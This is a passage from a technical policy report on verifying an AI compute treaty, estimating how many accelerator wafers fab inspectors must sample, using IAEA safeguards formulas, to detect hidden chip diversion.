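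The comparison with the most advanced models is less certain because their developers rarely publish such figures, and Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If OpenAI used a fifth of them on one training run for three months, at the same 40% utilization, the run would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The one-fifth share is only a guess, but the result suggests that 10,000 H100s running for a year would fall well short of the largest runs now possible.

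The table extends the calculation to the other goals and shows how long each stock of chips would take to reach two proposed limits on training.

| Dies, each used as one H100 | Operations in a year | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>27</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7 hours | about 10 months |
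| 1,000,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 42 minutes | 29 days |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above the lower limit, 10<sup>24</sup>. The upper limit, 10<sup>27</sup>, comes from two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, one by Miotti and colleagues and one by Aguirre. The right goal for a fab depends heavily on which limit a treaty adopts. A violator with 1,000 hidden dies could break the lower limit in a month. Even with 10,000 dies, a violator would need eight years to break the upper limit, by which time the chips would be badly out of date, so a goal nearer 100,000 dies might be enough if a treaty adopts that limit.

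A violator could also start from a model that someone else has trained. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a lower limit of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for further training of existing models, which 1,000 H100s would pass in three days. A violator could also skip training and use the hidden chips to run existing models in large numbers. Both uses are reasons to choose a lower goal than the training table alone would suggest.

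At the upper end of the range, a violator would have as many chips as a major AI company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2023. At the end of 2025, xAI had 600,000 to 700,000, and Anthropic probably had a million or more.

### Which hidden clusters could others find?

Intelligence services would be looking for violations alongside fab inspectors. If they could find any large hidden data centre, the goal for fab inspections could be fairly loose, because a violator would have nowhere to put a large number of diverted chips.

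The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is far too low to be a goal for wafer sampling. A single diverted wafer would exceed it, and inspectors could be confident of finding that wafer only by testing almost every wafer in the fab. Scher and colleagues expect their own limit to be hard to enforce in data centres too. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

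Koopmanschap and Barten also find a threshold at around 10,000 H100s. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect AI data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, which is enough to run about that many. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container.

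Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the evidence for this threshold is thin. It comes from one analysis, in which a classifier by Joshua Clymer found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. The threshold also assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the building. If somebody has, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

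It would be unwise to loosen the fab goal to 10,000 dies, enough to fill the largest site that satellites would miss, and rely on satellites to find larger clusters. A violator could split its accelerators among several sites. Scher and Thiergart describe 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, pooled into a single training run. Each centre would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Even if splitting the run made it 30% more expensive, they think a state determined to cheat could afford it. All 20 sites would be below the satellite threshold, so a violator might hide 100,000 accelerators without building anything that satellites could reliably find.

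Public researchers are getting better at finding AI data centres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026, at 86 sites. Most of the rest is presumably in ordinary commercial use, but a hidden project would be one of many unmapped sites.

### Smuggled chips and the world stock

Many accelerators are already diverted after they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China in violation of American export controls, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

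Epoch AI reached its estimate by two routes. The first adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for most of that. American prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion, and press reports suggest that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. Most of the allegations are unproven. Epoch AI discounts them for error, then scales them up, assuming that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives about 530,000. The second route multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000. Both estimates are imprecise, and the assumed detection rate is largely guesswork.

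To get the same computing power from the base-case fab, a violator would have to divert 13,200 wafers (660,000 divided by 50). Spread over 2024 and 2025, when most of the smuggling took place, this would be 550 wafers a month, or just over half a percent of the fab's output. So demand for undeclared accelerators is already large enough to make the 100,000-die goal realistic. A treaty that tracked every finished chip would make smuggling harder, and some of that demand might move to the fab.

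According to Epoch AI, companies worldwide had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Perhaps 16 million of the 20 million were already running. A million hidden dies would be 5% of the total sold, and 10,000 would be 0.05%.

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. They call the units chips, but the total matches Epoch AI's count in H100-equivalents. They expect further work to trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for.

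In the first year of a treaty, the largest source of hidden chips would be older accelerators, which inspectors at the fab could do very little about. If a million of these were missing, a diversion of 1,000 new dies would hardly matter, though a diversion of 100,000 would add a tenth to the problem. As inspectors found the older chips, or as those chips wore out, new production would become the main source and a stricter detection goal would be justified. A treaty might reasonably start with the goal of detecting a diversion of 100,000 dies and lower that to 10,000 within a few years.

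### From dies to wafers to a share of output

If each wafer yields 50 usable dies, a violator must divert D wafers, where D is the goal divided by 50. The share diverted is D divided by the number of wafers the fab starts. The base-case fab starts 1.2 million wafers a year, and a single TSMC phase starts about 25,000 a month, or 300,000 a year.

| Goal (dies) | Diverted wafers | Share of one month's starts | Share of one year's starts | Share of one phase's month |
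|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.0017% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 0.017% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 2% | 0.17% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 20% | 1.7% | 80% |

These are small amounts of production. The fab starts about 139 wafers an hour, so it would start enough wafers for 1,000 dies in about nine minutes, for 10,000 in under an hour and a half, and for 100,000 in about 14 hours. The 20 wafers needed for 1,000 dies would fit in a single carrier.

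The number of wafers a violator would need to divert depends on how many dies per wafer work. To get 10,000 usable dies, it would need 334 wafers at 30 usable dies per wafer, or 182 at 55. This uncertainty is small compared with the tenfold gap between one goal and the next.

A violator could not realistically take a million dies in one month. The fab would have to record 20,000 accelerator wafers as something else, but in the 2026 product mix it would make only about 40,000 non-AI wafers a month. Half of its supposed phone and computer chips would then be accelerators, and customers would be waiting for the missing chips. In the 2027 mix, the fab would make only 14,000 non-AI wafers a month, fewer than the 20,000 it would have to disguise. The violator would also need memory and packaging for a million accelerators, at a time when a few American companies take nearly all the memory. The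 violator would have to spread the diversion over a year or more, at about 1,700 wafers a month.

A violator could also spread out a smaller diversion, taking about 17 wafers a month, or 0.017% of output, to get 10,000 dies in a year. If inspectors test the same fraction of wafers every month, spreading the diversion out does not improve the violator's overall odds of avoiding detection, because each diverted wafer is just as likely to be selected. But inspectors may not discover the diversion until late in the year, when many of the dies are already in use. The violator also benefits if inspectors come for only part of the year or treat a low monthly total as harmless.

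The share of output also depends on which list of wafers inspectors sample from. The same 200 wafers are 0.2% of the whole fab's monthly output, 0.8% of a single phase's, and about 1.4% of the non-AI wafers in the 2027 mix. If inspectors have good reason to believe accelerators could be hidden in only one part of the fab, they can reach the same sampling fraction with far fewer tests. They lose that advantage if the operator can move wafers to another phase, and TSMC already sends some wafers between buildings.

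### Newer chips and better algorithms

A goal expressed in dies becomes out of date as the dies improve. If h is the number of H100-equivalents that one die provides, then the wafers needed for a given amount of computing power are

D = H100-equivalents ÷ (50 × h).

To get 10,000 H100-equivalents, a violator would have to divert 200 wafers of H100 dies. Blackwell dies are each worth about 1.14 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, so about 175 wafers would be enough. If a later die were worth two H100s, the violator would need only 100 wafers, and inspectors would be looking for half as many diverted wafers in the same fab as with H100s. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which one Google TPU v7 chip already equals about 2.3 H100s.

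Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity, and Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. If satellites keep missing sites below 10 megawatts, the largest site they miss would have about 2.5 times as much computing power after two years.

Better training methods lower the number further and faster. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. If that rate continued, a goal of 200 wafers would have to fall to about 67 after one year and 22 after two to keep the same model out of reach. The research bans in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues are meant to slow this progress, so the goal might fall less steeply under it, though nobody knows how well such bans would work.

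In some treaties, however, the main worry would be that one state secretly overtakes another, and a fixed number of hidden chips matters less as everyone's legal fleets grow. Ten thousand H100s equalled a tenth of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2023 and about 0.6% at the end of 2025. The parties to such a treaty could let the goal rise with the size of the largest declared fleets. Under a treaty that stops development at a fixed level of ability, the parties would have to keep lowering it.

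Either way, it would be better to write the goal in H100-equivalents and have technical staff convert it to dies and wafers each year. The conversion would also have to account for changes in the arithmetic AI companies use.

### Who would set the goal?

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that a standing advisory group of safeguards experts spent several years on the nuclear figures and sent them to the IAEA in 1977. The group described them as provisional guidelines, but they later entered the agency's glossary and have proved hard to change. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. It estimated that a technically advanced state could make a one-kiloton weapon with 1 kg of plutonium. The glossary's 2022 edition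 still gives 8 kg.

Accelerators change much faster than plutonium does, so a goal that lasted for decades would be useless. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a procedure that could be adapted for fabs. The head of its technical body may immediately change training limits and cluster sizes if delay would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it, and each council member has a veto. This would allow a quick response to a new chip, but the United States or China could veto any stricter goal that affected its own fabs.

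Governments will also be tempted to choose a goal that suits the number of tests they will allow. Cochran notes that limited resources and resistance from member states kept IAEA inspections less frequent than the agency's own targets required. If the same happened at a fab, it would be more honest to keep the goal at the number of chips thought to be dangerous and report a lower detection probability, because raising the goal to match the number of tests would make the inspections look more effective than they were.

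Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its leading-edge fabs, might have no formal say in setting the goal. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without joining the treaty, as it already does for nuclear material through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. Its fabs would then bear most of the burden of a strict goal that other governments chose. That is a good reason to give Taiwanese engineers a place on the technical body that proposes the goal.

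## How many wafers must be sampled for a stated chance of detection?

Once a treaty has set a goal quantity, the sample size depends on three numbers: the number of wafers on the list (N), the number of those that were diverted (D), and the risk of missing every diverted wafer that governments will accept (β). At the base-case fab, inspectors who want a 95% chance of finding at least one of 200 diverted wafers, which hold 10,000 usable dies, must test about 1,490 of the month's 100,000 wafers. The sample rises to about 13,900 if 20 wafers are diverted and falls to about 150 if 2,000 are.

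These figures and the other fab figures below come from applying standard formulas to the base case. They assume a complete list, a random draw and a test that always recognises a diverted wafer. A less reliable test would require a larger sample.

### The chance of missing every diverted wafer

Suppose that 200 of the 100,000 wafers on the list are diverted, and that inspectors draw wafers one at a time without putting any back. The first wafer is an ordinary one with probability 99,800/100,000, or 99.8%. If it is, 99,799 ordinary wafers remain among the 99,999 still on the list, so the probability for the second draw is lower by about two parts in a hundred million. Inspectors miss the diversion only if they draw an ordinary wafer every time. The chance of that is the product of the separate probabilities, which for a sample of n wafers is

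β = (N − D)/N × (N − D − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − D − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

Statisticians call the rule behind this product the hypergeometric distribution. It gives the chance of finding any particular number of marked items in a sample drawn without replacement, and the product above is its value for zero. Wendelberger, in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, writes the same thing with factorials, for audits of nuclear material at the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States:

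β = (N − D)! (N − n)! / [N! (N − D − n)!]

This cannot be solved algebraically for n, so Wendelberger's program tries one sample size after another and stops at the first for which β is low enough.

A second product gives the same answer and is easier to approximate. It follows the diverted wafers instead of the inspectors. A sample of n wafers leaves N − n untested, so the first diverted wafer escapes with probability (N − n)/N. If it does, N − n − 1 untested places remain for the second, out of N − 1 places in all, and so on for each diverted wafer:

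β = (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − n − D + 1)/(N − D + 1)

With 200 diverted wafers, this product has 200 factors regardless of sample size. Each factor is close to 1 − n/N, the fraction of listed wafers that inspectors don't test.

The chance of a miss is zero only when the sample is larger than the number of ordinary wafers. If 200 of 100,000 wafers are diverted, inspectors would have to test 99,801, so a treaty has to allow some risk of a miss.

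### The IAEA's approximation

If every factor in the second product were equal to the first, the chance of a miss would be (1 − n/N)<sup>D</sup>. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, start from this relation in the form 1 − n/N = β<sup>1/D</sup>. Solving it for the sample size gives

n ≈ N(1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>)

The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) gives this formula, with the result rounded up to the next whole number. In one of its examples, a fuel plant holds 12,000 items with 20 kg of uranium in each. A state that wanted 1,500 kg would have to falsify at least 75 items, and inspectors would have to check 470 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 75.

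In the base case, inspectors want a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of 200 wafers, so β is 0.05. The natural logarithm of β is −2.9957, and dividing it by 200 gives −0.014979. The exponential of that is 0.985133, the share of the list that inspectors can leave untested. They must therefore test the remaining 1.4867%, or 1,487 wafers.

This is slightly more than they need. The factors in the true product shrink a little from one to the next, because each diverted wafer that escapes testing leaves one fewer untested place for the others. With 1,487 tests, the first factor is 0.98513 and the two-hundredth is 0.98510. Treating them all as equal to the first overstates the chance of a miss, so the formula can overstate the number of tests needed but never understates it. A closer approximation in the IAEA manual replaces N with N − (D − 1)/2, which uses a factor from the middle of the product.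 It gives 1,486 wafers, which is also the exact answer.

Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared the two methods for the IAEA. In every case relevant to nuclear safeguards, the exact sample was the same size as the approximate one or up to three items smaller. They recommend the exact calculation where samples are expensive. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, make a similar case for South Korea's own inspections. They explain that the IAEA adopted the approximation so that inspectors could use hand-held calculators, and they regard the extra samples as a waste of inspectors' time. The waste can be noticeable in a nuclear plant where the whole sample is a few dozen items, but in the fab it is one wafer in 1,487.

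Wendelberger describes how a sample can come out too small when the assumed number of defective items is not a whole number. A 3% defect rate in 78 items, for example, implies an impossible 2.34 defective items. Some software still accepts 2.34 in the factorial formula and returns a sample of 56. Wendelberger instead assumes two defective items with 66% probability and three with 34%, and gets 58. Planners at a fab can avoid the problem by setting D to the smallest whole number of wafers that would reach the goal quantity.

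### Sample sizes for the base-case fab

The table gives the exact number of wafers that inspectors must test each month, out of 100,000.

| Diverted wafers | Usable dies | 50% chance of detection | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 3,407 | 10,874 | 13,910 | 20,566 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 346 | 1,144 | 1,486 | 2,275 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 35 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 | 4 | 11 | 14 | 21 |

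The IAEA formula gives the same number or up to three more in each of these sixteen cases, which fits what Krieger and Burr found for nuclear plants.

The sample size depends far more on the goal quantity than on the detection probability. Cutting the goal quantity to a tenth multiplies the sample by nearly ten. Raising the chance of detection from 50% to 95% multiplies it by about four, and going from 95% to 99% increases it by roughly half again. Each extra batch of tests of the same size cuts the remaining chance of a miss by the same proportion. With 200 diverted wafers, the chance of missing them all is 50% after 346 tests, about 25% after 692, and about 12% after 1,038.

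Uncertainty about the number of usable dies per wafer has a smaller effect. For a goal of 10,000 dies and a 95% chance of detection, the sample would be 1,486 wafers at 50 usable dies per wafer, about 890 at 30, and about 1,630 at 55.

A goal of 100,000 dies, which might be a reasonable starting point for a treaty, requires sampling about five wafers a day. A goal of 10,000 dies requires about 50 a day, and a goal of 1,000 dies requires more than 460 a day, or about one wafer in seven.

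### The same fraction at any fab

The size of the fab enters the IAEA formula only as a multiplier. The sampling fraction, n/N, is 1 − β<sup>1/D</sup>, and the length of the list does not appear in it. When D is more than a few dozen, this is very nearly −ln(β)/D. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which gives a convenient rule:

sampling fraction for a 95% chance of detection ≈ 3/D

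The 3 becomes 0.7 for a 50% chance of detection, 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%. The rule overstates the required sample when very few wafers are diverted. For a 95% chance of detection with 20 diverted wafers, it gives a sample of 15% of all wafers, when 13.9% is enough. With two, it gives an impossible 150%, when about 78% is enough.

Each diverted wafer's chance of being tested equals the share of wafers the inspectors test. If they test 1.49%, each of the 200 diverted wafers has a 1.49% chance of being tested, and the violator needs all 200 to escape. Adding another 100,000 ordinary wafers to the list doesn't change those chances if inspectors still test 1.49%. The next table keeps the number of diverted wafers at 200 and the detection probability at 95%.

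| List of wafers | Wafers on the list | Wafers to test | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| One TSMC phase, one month | 25,000 | 371 | 1.48% |
| Base-case fab, one month | 100,000 | 1,486 | 1.49% |
| All of TSMC's 3 nm lines in mid-2026 (high estimate), one month | 175,000 | 2,601 | 1.49% |
| Base-case fab, one year | 1,200,000 | 17,839 | 1.49% |

The number of wafers inspectors must test therefore grows in proportion to production capacity. If TSMC doubled its 3 nm capacity and the goal stayed at 10,000 dies, they would have to test twice as many wafers. Dividing the same capacity among several buildings makes little difference. Testing 371 wafers in each of seven phases comes to 2,597, almost the same as for a single site of the same total size.

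This holds as long as the goal applies to all seven phases together. If a treaty set a separate goal of 10,000 dies for each phase, inspectors would do the same testing, but a violator who took slightly less than the goal from every phase would have nearly 70,000 dies. The inspectors would be almost certain to find some of those 1,400 wafers, so the separate goals would mostly mislead people about what the inspections could detect. It would be clearer to set one goal for a whole country and sample the resulting fraction of wafers at each of its fabs.

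The last row of the table covers a violator who spreads the 200 wafers over a year, at about 17 a month. Inspectors still test about 1,487 wafers a month, or 17,839 over the year. In any one month they have only a 22% chance of finding a diverted wafer, but the violator has to escape detection in all twelve months, and the chance of that is 0.78¹², or about 5%. The chance of at least one discovery passes 50% in the third month, when the violator has started about 50 wafers.

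A treaty can therefore set its goal for a whole year without requiring more tests. The frequency of visits doesn't change the total either. Inspectors who came every three months and sampled from the 300,000 wafers then in production would test about 4,460 per visit, or 17,840 a year. However, they would detect undeclared chips later, and some of the wafers would be too unfinished to test.

The IAEA manual proves a general version of this for nuclear plants. Inspectors sort items into groups, such as powder, pellets and finished fuel, and a state might take a little from each. The manual sets the sample size for each group as if the whole diversion came from that group. If a state takes a fraction r of its total from one group, the chance of missing that part is about β<sup>r</sup>. The fractions add up to one, so multiplying these chances gives a chance of about β of missing the whole diversion.

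In the manual's example, a state diverts 1,500 kg of uranium, split among five groups of items. Inspectors would have about a 30% chance of missing the diversion in each of the two largest groups, and a 74% to 85% chance in each of the other three. The chance of missing it in all five is 4.4%, slightly below the 5% that the plan allows. The same calculation applies to a fab, with the months of a year in place of the groups in a nuclear plant.

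### Why samples of 59 and 299 are too small

Auditors often use much smaller samples for very large stocks. Wendelberger's tables follow the US Department of Energy's minimum requirements, which call for 95% confidence of detecting a defect rate set separately for each category of nuclear material. The rate is 3% for the most sensitive category, and 5% and 10% for the others. In large inventories, these rates require samples of 99, 59 and 29 items respectively, whether there are 15,000 items or 10 million.

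The sample sizes stay the same because, at a fixed rate, the number of defective items grows with the stock. If a share r of N items is defective, then D = rN, and the 3/D rule gives a sample of 3N/(rN), or 3/r, which doesn't depend on N. At 5% the rule gives 60, close to the exact 59. At 1% it gives 300, and the exact figure for a very large stock is 299.

In the base-case fab, 5% of a month's wafers is 5,000 wafers, or 250,000 usable dies. A sample of 59 wafers has a 95% chance of detecting a diversion that large, but an 11% chance if 200 wafers are diverted and about a 1% chance if 20 are. A sample of 299 has a 95% chance of detecting 1,000 diverted wafers, or 50,000 dies, a 45% chance of detecting 200, and a 6% chance of detecting 20. For either sample size, the chance of detecting a given number of diverted wafers falls as the fab's output grows. With 175,000 wafers on the list, a sample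 of 299 reaches a 95% chance only when at least 1,750 wafers, or 87,500 dies, are diverted.

Plant-health inspectors, who check imported crops and timber for pests, have the same choice between a rate and a number. The International Plant Protection Convention's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2008) has tables for detecting a fixed rate of infestation. To detect a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, an inspector must examine 95 units out of 100, 155 out of 200, or 225 out of 500, and the required sample levels off as consignments get larger. But a 1% rate means ten infested units in a consignment of 1,000 and a hundred in one of 10,000. A country that cares how many pests enter can instead set a limit on the number of infested units in each consignment and choose a sample size that would detect that number.

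The same standard cautions against sampling a fixed proportion of every consignment, such as 2%, because the results then vary with the size of the consignment. That advice is sound when the aim is to detect a fixed rate, but it should be reversed at a fab, where the aim is to catch a fixed number of wafers. Sampling a fixed proportion gives the same chance of detection at every plant, whereas a fixed sample of 299 wafers gives a much better chance at a small plant than at a large one.

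A rate could suit a treaty whose goal rises with everyone's declared fleets. If the goal were always 0.2% of output, inspectors would never need to test more than 1,497 wafers for a 95% chance of detection, however large the fab became. But under a treaty that stops development at a fixed level, a rate would increase the number of chips a violator could hope to hide each time the fab added a production line.

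### Testing only the wafers that could be hiding accelerators

Inspectors looking for relabelled wafers can exclude wafers declared as accelerators from sampling. This reduces the number of wafers to sample from without removing any diverted ones, so the required sample size falls in proportion.

In the 2026 product mix, about 40,000 of the base-case fab's 100,000 monthly wafers are for non-AI products. If the 200 diverted wafers are among those 40,000, testing 594 wafers from that group gives a 95% chance of detection, compared with 1,486 if the sample is drawn from all 100,000. With only 14,000 non-AI wafers, as in the 2027 mix, the sample falls to 207. If only 20 wafers are diverted, the sample is about 5,560 in the 2026 mix and 1,950 in the 2027 mix. A strict detection goal is therefore much more practical when declared accelerators make up most of the fab's production.

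The true saving would be smaller, because the 40% leaves out server processors and networking chips, and a violator could also declare accelerators as either of these. If including them added 10,000 wafers a month to the list, the sample would rise from 594 to 742 wafers.

Shortening the list further by guessing which product a violator would choose would also be risky. If inspectors tested only phone processors, the violator would label its accelerators as another product. The IAEA manual treats this as a game in which the state picks the hiding place with the best chance of success and the inspectors pick the sample sizes that minimize that chance. For items of equal value, the solution is to test about the same fraction of every group. In the manual's uranium example, the game gives sample sizes of 479 and 477 for the two largest groups, compared with 470 and 475 from the simple formula,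 and the same sample sizes for the other five.

Where items differ in value, both methods call for more testing of the valuable ones. At a site that runs two process nodes, a violator might be able to hide 50 H100-equivalents on each wafer from the older node and 100 on each wafer from the newer one. The violator would then need 200 older wafers or 100 newer ones to get 10,000 H100-equivalents, so inspectors should test about 1.5% of the older node's wafers and 3% of the newer node's. The two-to-one difference is only an illustration. The parties could update the fractions each year as chips improve.

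Inspectors may sometimes have reason to suspect one product, such as a customer complaint about missing chips. The International Plant Protection Convention allows inspectors to target the parts of a consignment most likely to be infested, but warns that a targeted sample can't support any statement about the probability of infestation in the whole consignment. At a fab, it would be best to run targeted tests in addition to the full random sample.

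### Which detection probability?

The IAEA has no single detection probability that a chip treaty could borrow. Cochran notes that when the agency's advisory group began to quantify safeguards in the 1970s, "risk of detection" was one of four terms that needed a figure. In the 1982 manual, the planner supplies β, the chance of a miss, and the worked examples use 0.05. Lee and colleagues report that the agency accepts a higher β for states it considers more credible or facilities it considers less sensitive.

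Other fields mostly use 90% or 95%. Shavit and Baker use 90% for installed chips, and the Department of Energy requires 95%. The International Plant Protection Convention calls 95% common. It lets countries ask for more for crops meant for planting rather than eating, but warns that very high levels quickly become hard to achieve. None of these figures comes from a calculation of what would stop a government from cheating.

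The IAEA's 2022 glossary states that absolute assurance is impossible. It says that deterrence should increase with the agency's ability to detect violations, but describes the deterrent effect as "essentially non-quantifiable". For a fab, even a 50% chance of detection might deter a government that expected discovery to end the treaty and start a race. Achieving that chance would take 346 tests a month, less than a quarter of the number needed for 95%. At that rate of testing, a violator who took 200 wafers in each of four months would face a 94% chance of discovery.

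However, a government that needed only one batch of 10,000 dies might accept a 50% chance of detection, especially if it thought it could blame the fab for any wafer that inspectors found. A detection probability of 90% or more seems safer when the goal marks the point of real danger. Raising the probability from 90% to 95% adds 342 wafers a month to the sample in the base case, which is small compared with the effect of changing the goal.

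Copying the IAEA's practice of testing less in trusted states would also be difficult. A treaty between the United States and China would have few parties, and those two would be monitoring each other. Neither is likely to accept more tests than its rival on the grounds that it is less trustworthy. The parties could more easily agree to vary the testing rate by facility, with fewer tests at fabs whose machines cannot make competitive accelerators.

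### The same calculation for installed chips

Shavit's formula for sampling chips in data centres looks more complicated, but most of it is the same calculation. In each monitoring period, inspectors must examine at least s chips, where

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e<sup>−fT<sub>m</sub></sup>))] × T<sub>m</sub>/T

Here p is the detection probability, so 1 − p is β. H is the number of operations in the forbidden training run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. The run needs H/(aT) chips, which corresponds to D. The owner's total stock of chips, C, corresponds to N.

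The exponential term, which does not appear in the base case, accounts for chips that have not yet recorded a snapshot of their work and so give inspectors nothing to find. Chips record snapshots at random moments, on average f times a day. Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days and a monitoring period, T<sub>m</sub>, of 30 days, so about 5% of the chips in a forbidden run would have no snapshot after one period. This has the same effect as a test that misses one diverted wafer in twenty. The final factor, T<sub>m</sub>/T, spreads the samples over the life of the run. If the run lasts a year, inspectors examine about a twelfth of the yearly total each month.

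Shavit applied the formula to three existing language models and three projections of much larger ones, for a 90% chance of detection. The first number column shows how many H100s it would take to finish each training run in a year. The other columns show how many chips to inspect each year, depending on how many the owner has.

| Training run | H100s needed | Owner has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
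|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla with 280 billion parameters (projected) | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla with 1 trillion (projected) | 4,030 | too few chips | 60 | 6,020 |
| Chinchilla with 10 trillion (projected) | 412,000 | too few chips | too few chips | 58 |

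Each row shows the same pattern as the fab estimates. Inspectors would examine about 3% of the chips every year to catch a run the size of PaLM, whether the owner had a thousand chips or ten million. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, which needs only ten chips, they would examine 24%. For a PaLM-sized run and an owner with 100,000 chips, the IAEA formula gives about 2,800 inspections, assuming that every chip in the run has a snapshot. Shavit's figure of 2,980 is higher mainly because he allows for the possibility that 5% of those chips have none.

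The rest of the difference arises because Shavit's formula treats each draw as independent, as if inspectors put every chip back before drawing the next and could pick the same one twice. This hardly matters when the sample is a small part of the stock, and the International Plant Protection Convention accepts the simplification for samples below 5% of a consignment. For 20 diverted wafers in the base-case fab, where the sample is 14% of the list, the formula would give about 14,980 tests instead of 13,910. For a single diverted wafer, it would give almost 300,000 draws from a list of 100,000, although testing 95,000 different wafers would be enough.

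Shavit also considered an owner who trains on fewer chips for longer, which resembles a fab spreading its diversion over a year. The chips are then harder to find in any one month, but inspectors have more months to find them. In the cases Shavit calculated, making the run up to 100 times longer than planned reduced the chance of detection by less than 5%. The owner would also finish the forbidden model much later.

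Several owners could try to evade inspection by each lending a few chips to a shared run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from the combined stock, which requires many more inspections. Similarly, a state could take 50 wafers from each of four fabs. If all four have the base case's capacity, inspectors must test about 1,490 wafers a month in each, or nearly 6,000 in total, to keep a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 200.

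## How many frontier-class chips could still slip through?

If inspectors test 1% of the wafers in the base-case fab, or 1,000 a month, a violator can divert 298 wafers and still have a 5% chance of escaping. Those wafers would carry 14,900 usable accelerator dies. The figure comes from the same formula as the sample sizes, solved for the number of diverted wafers instead of the number of tests. If f is the sampling fraction, the largest diversion that keeps at least a 5% chance of escape is

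D = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

rounded down to a whole wafer. For f = 1%, this is −2.9957 divided by −0.01005, or 298.07.

All the fab figures below are calculations from the base case, on the same assumptions as the sample sizes.

### The largest diversion with a 5% chance of escape

| Share of wafers tested | Tests a month | Diverted wafers | Usable dies | Two-die packages | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
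| 0.1% | 100 | 2,994 | 149,700 | 74,850 | 170,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 298 | 14,900 | 7,450 | 17,000 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 58 | 2,900 | 1,450 | 3,300 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 28 | 1,400 | 700 | 1,600 |

The last column counts each package as a B200, equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, and ignores the few packages that fail in assembly. At 30 usable dies per wafer instead of 50, the figures for dies, packages and H100-equivalents would all be 40% lower. In the first row, the formula slightly overstates how many wafers a violator could hide; an exact count for a single month gives 2,949. In the other rows, it is off by at most one wafer.

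Ten times as much testing cuts the number of chips that could slip through to about a tenth. At 1% sampling, that number is small compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, but large compared with some of the limits in proposed treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals that would prohibit computing above a certain speed. Miotti and colleagues set the limit at 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, or about 10,100 H100-equivalents, and Aguirre sets it ten times higher. A violator facing 1% sampling might collect enough chips to exceed the lower limit but not the higher one, and at 5% it would stay below both. However, both proposals also require a licence at a hundredth of those speeds, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents, and even 10% sampling could let through 1,600, which is above both licence thresholds.

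The 1,000 tests in a 1% sample can detect smaller diversions if inspectors can exclude declared accelerator wafers from sampling. The 2026 product mix includes 40,000 non-AI wafers, so 1,000 tests would cover 2.5% of them, and the largest diversion with a 5% chance of escaping detection would fall to 118 wafers, or 5,900 dies. The 2027 mix includes only 14,000 non-AI wafers, which would reduce that diversion to 40 wafers, or 2,000 dies.

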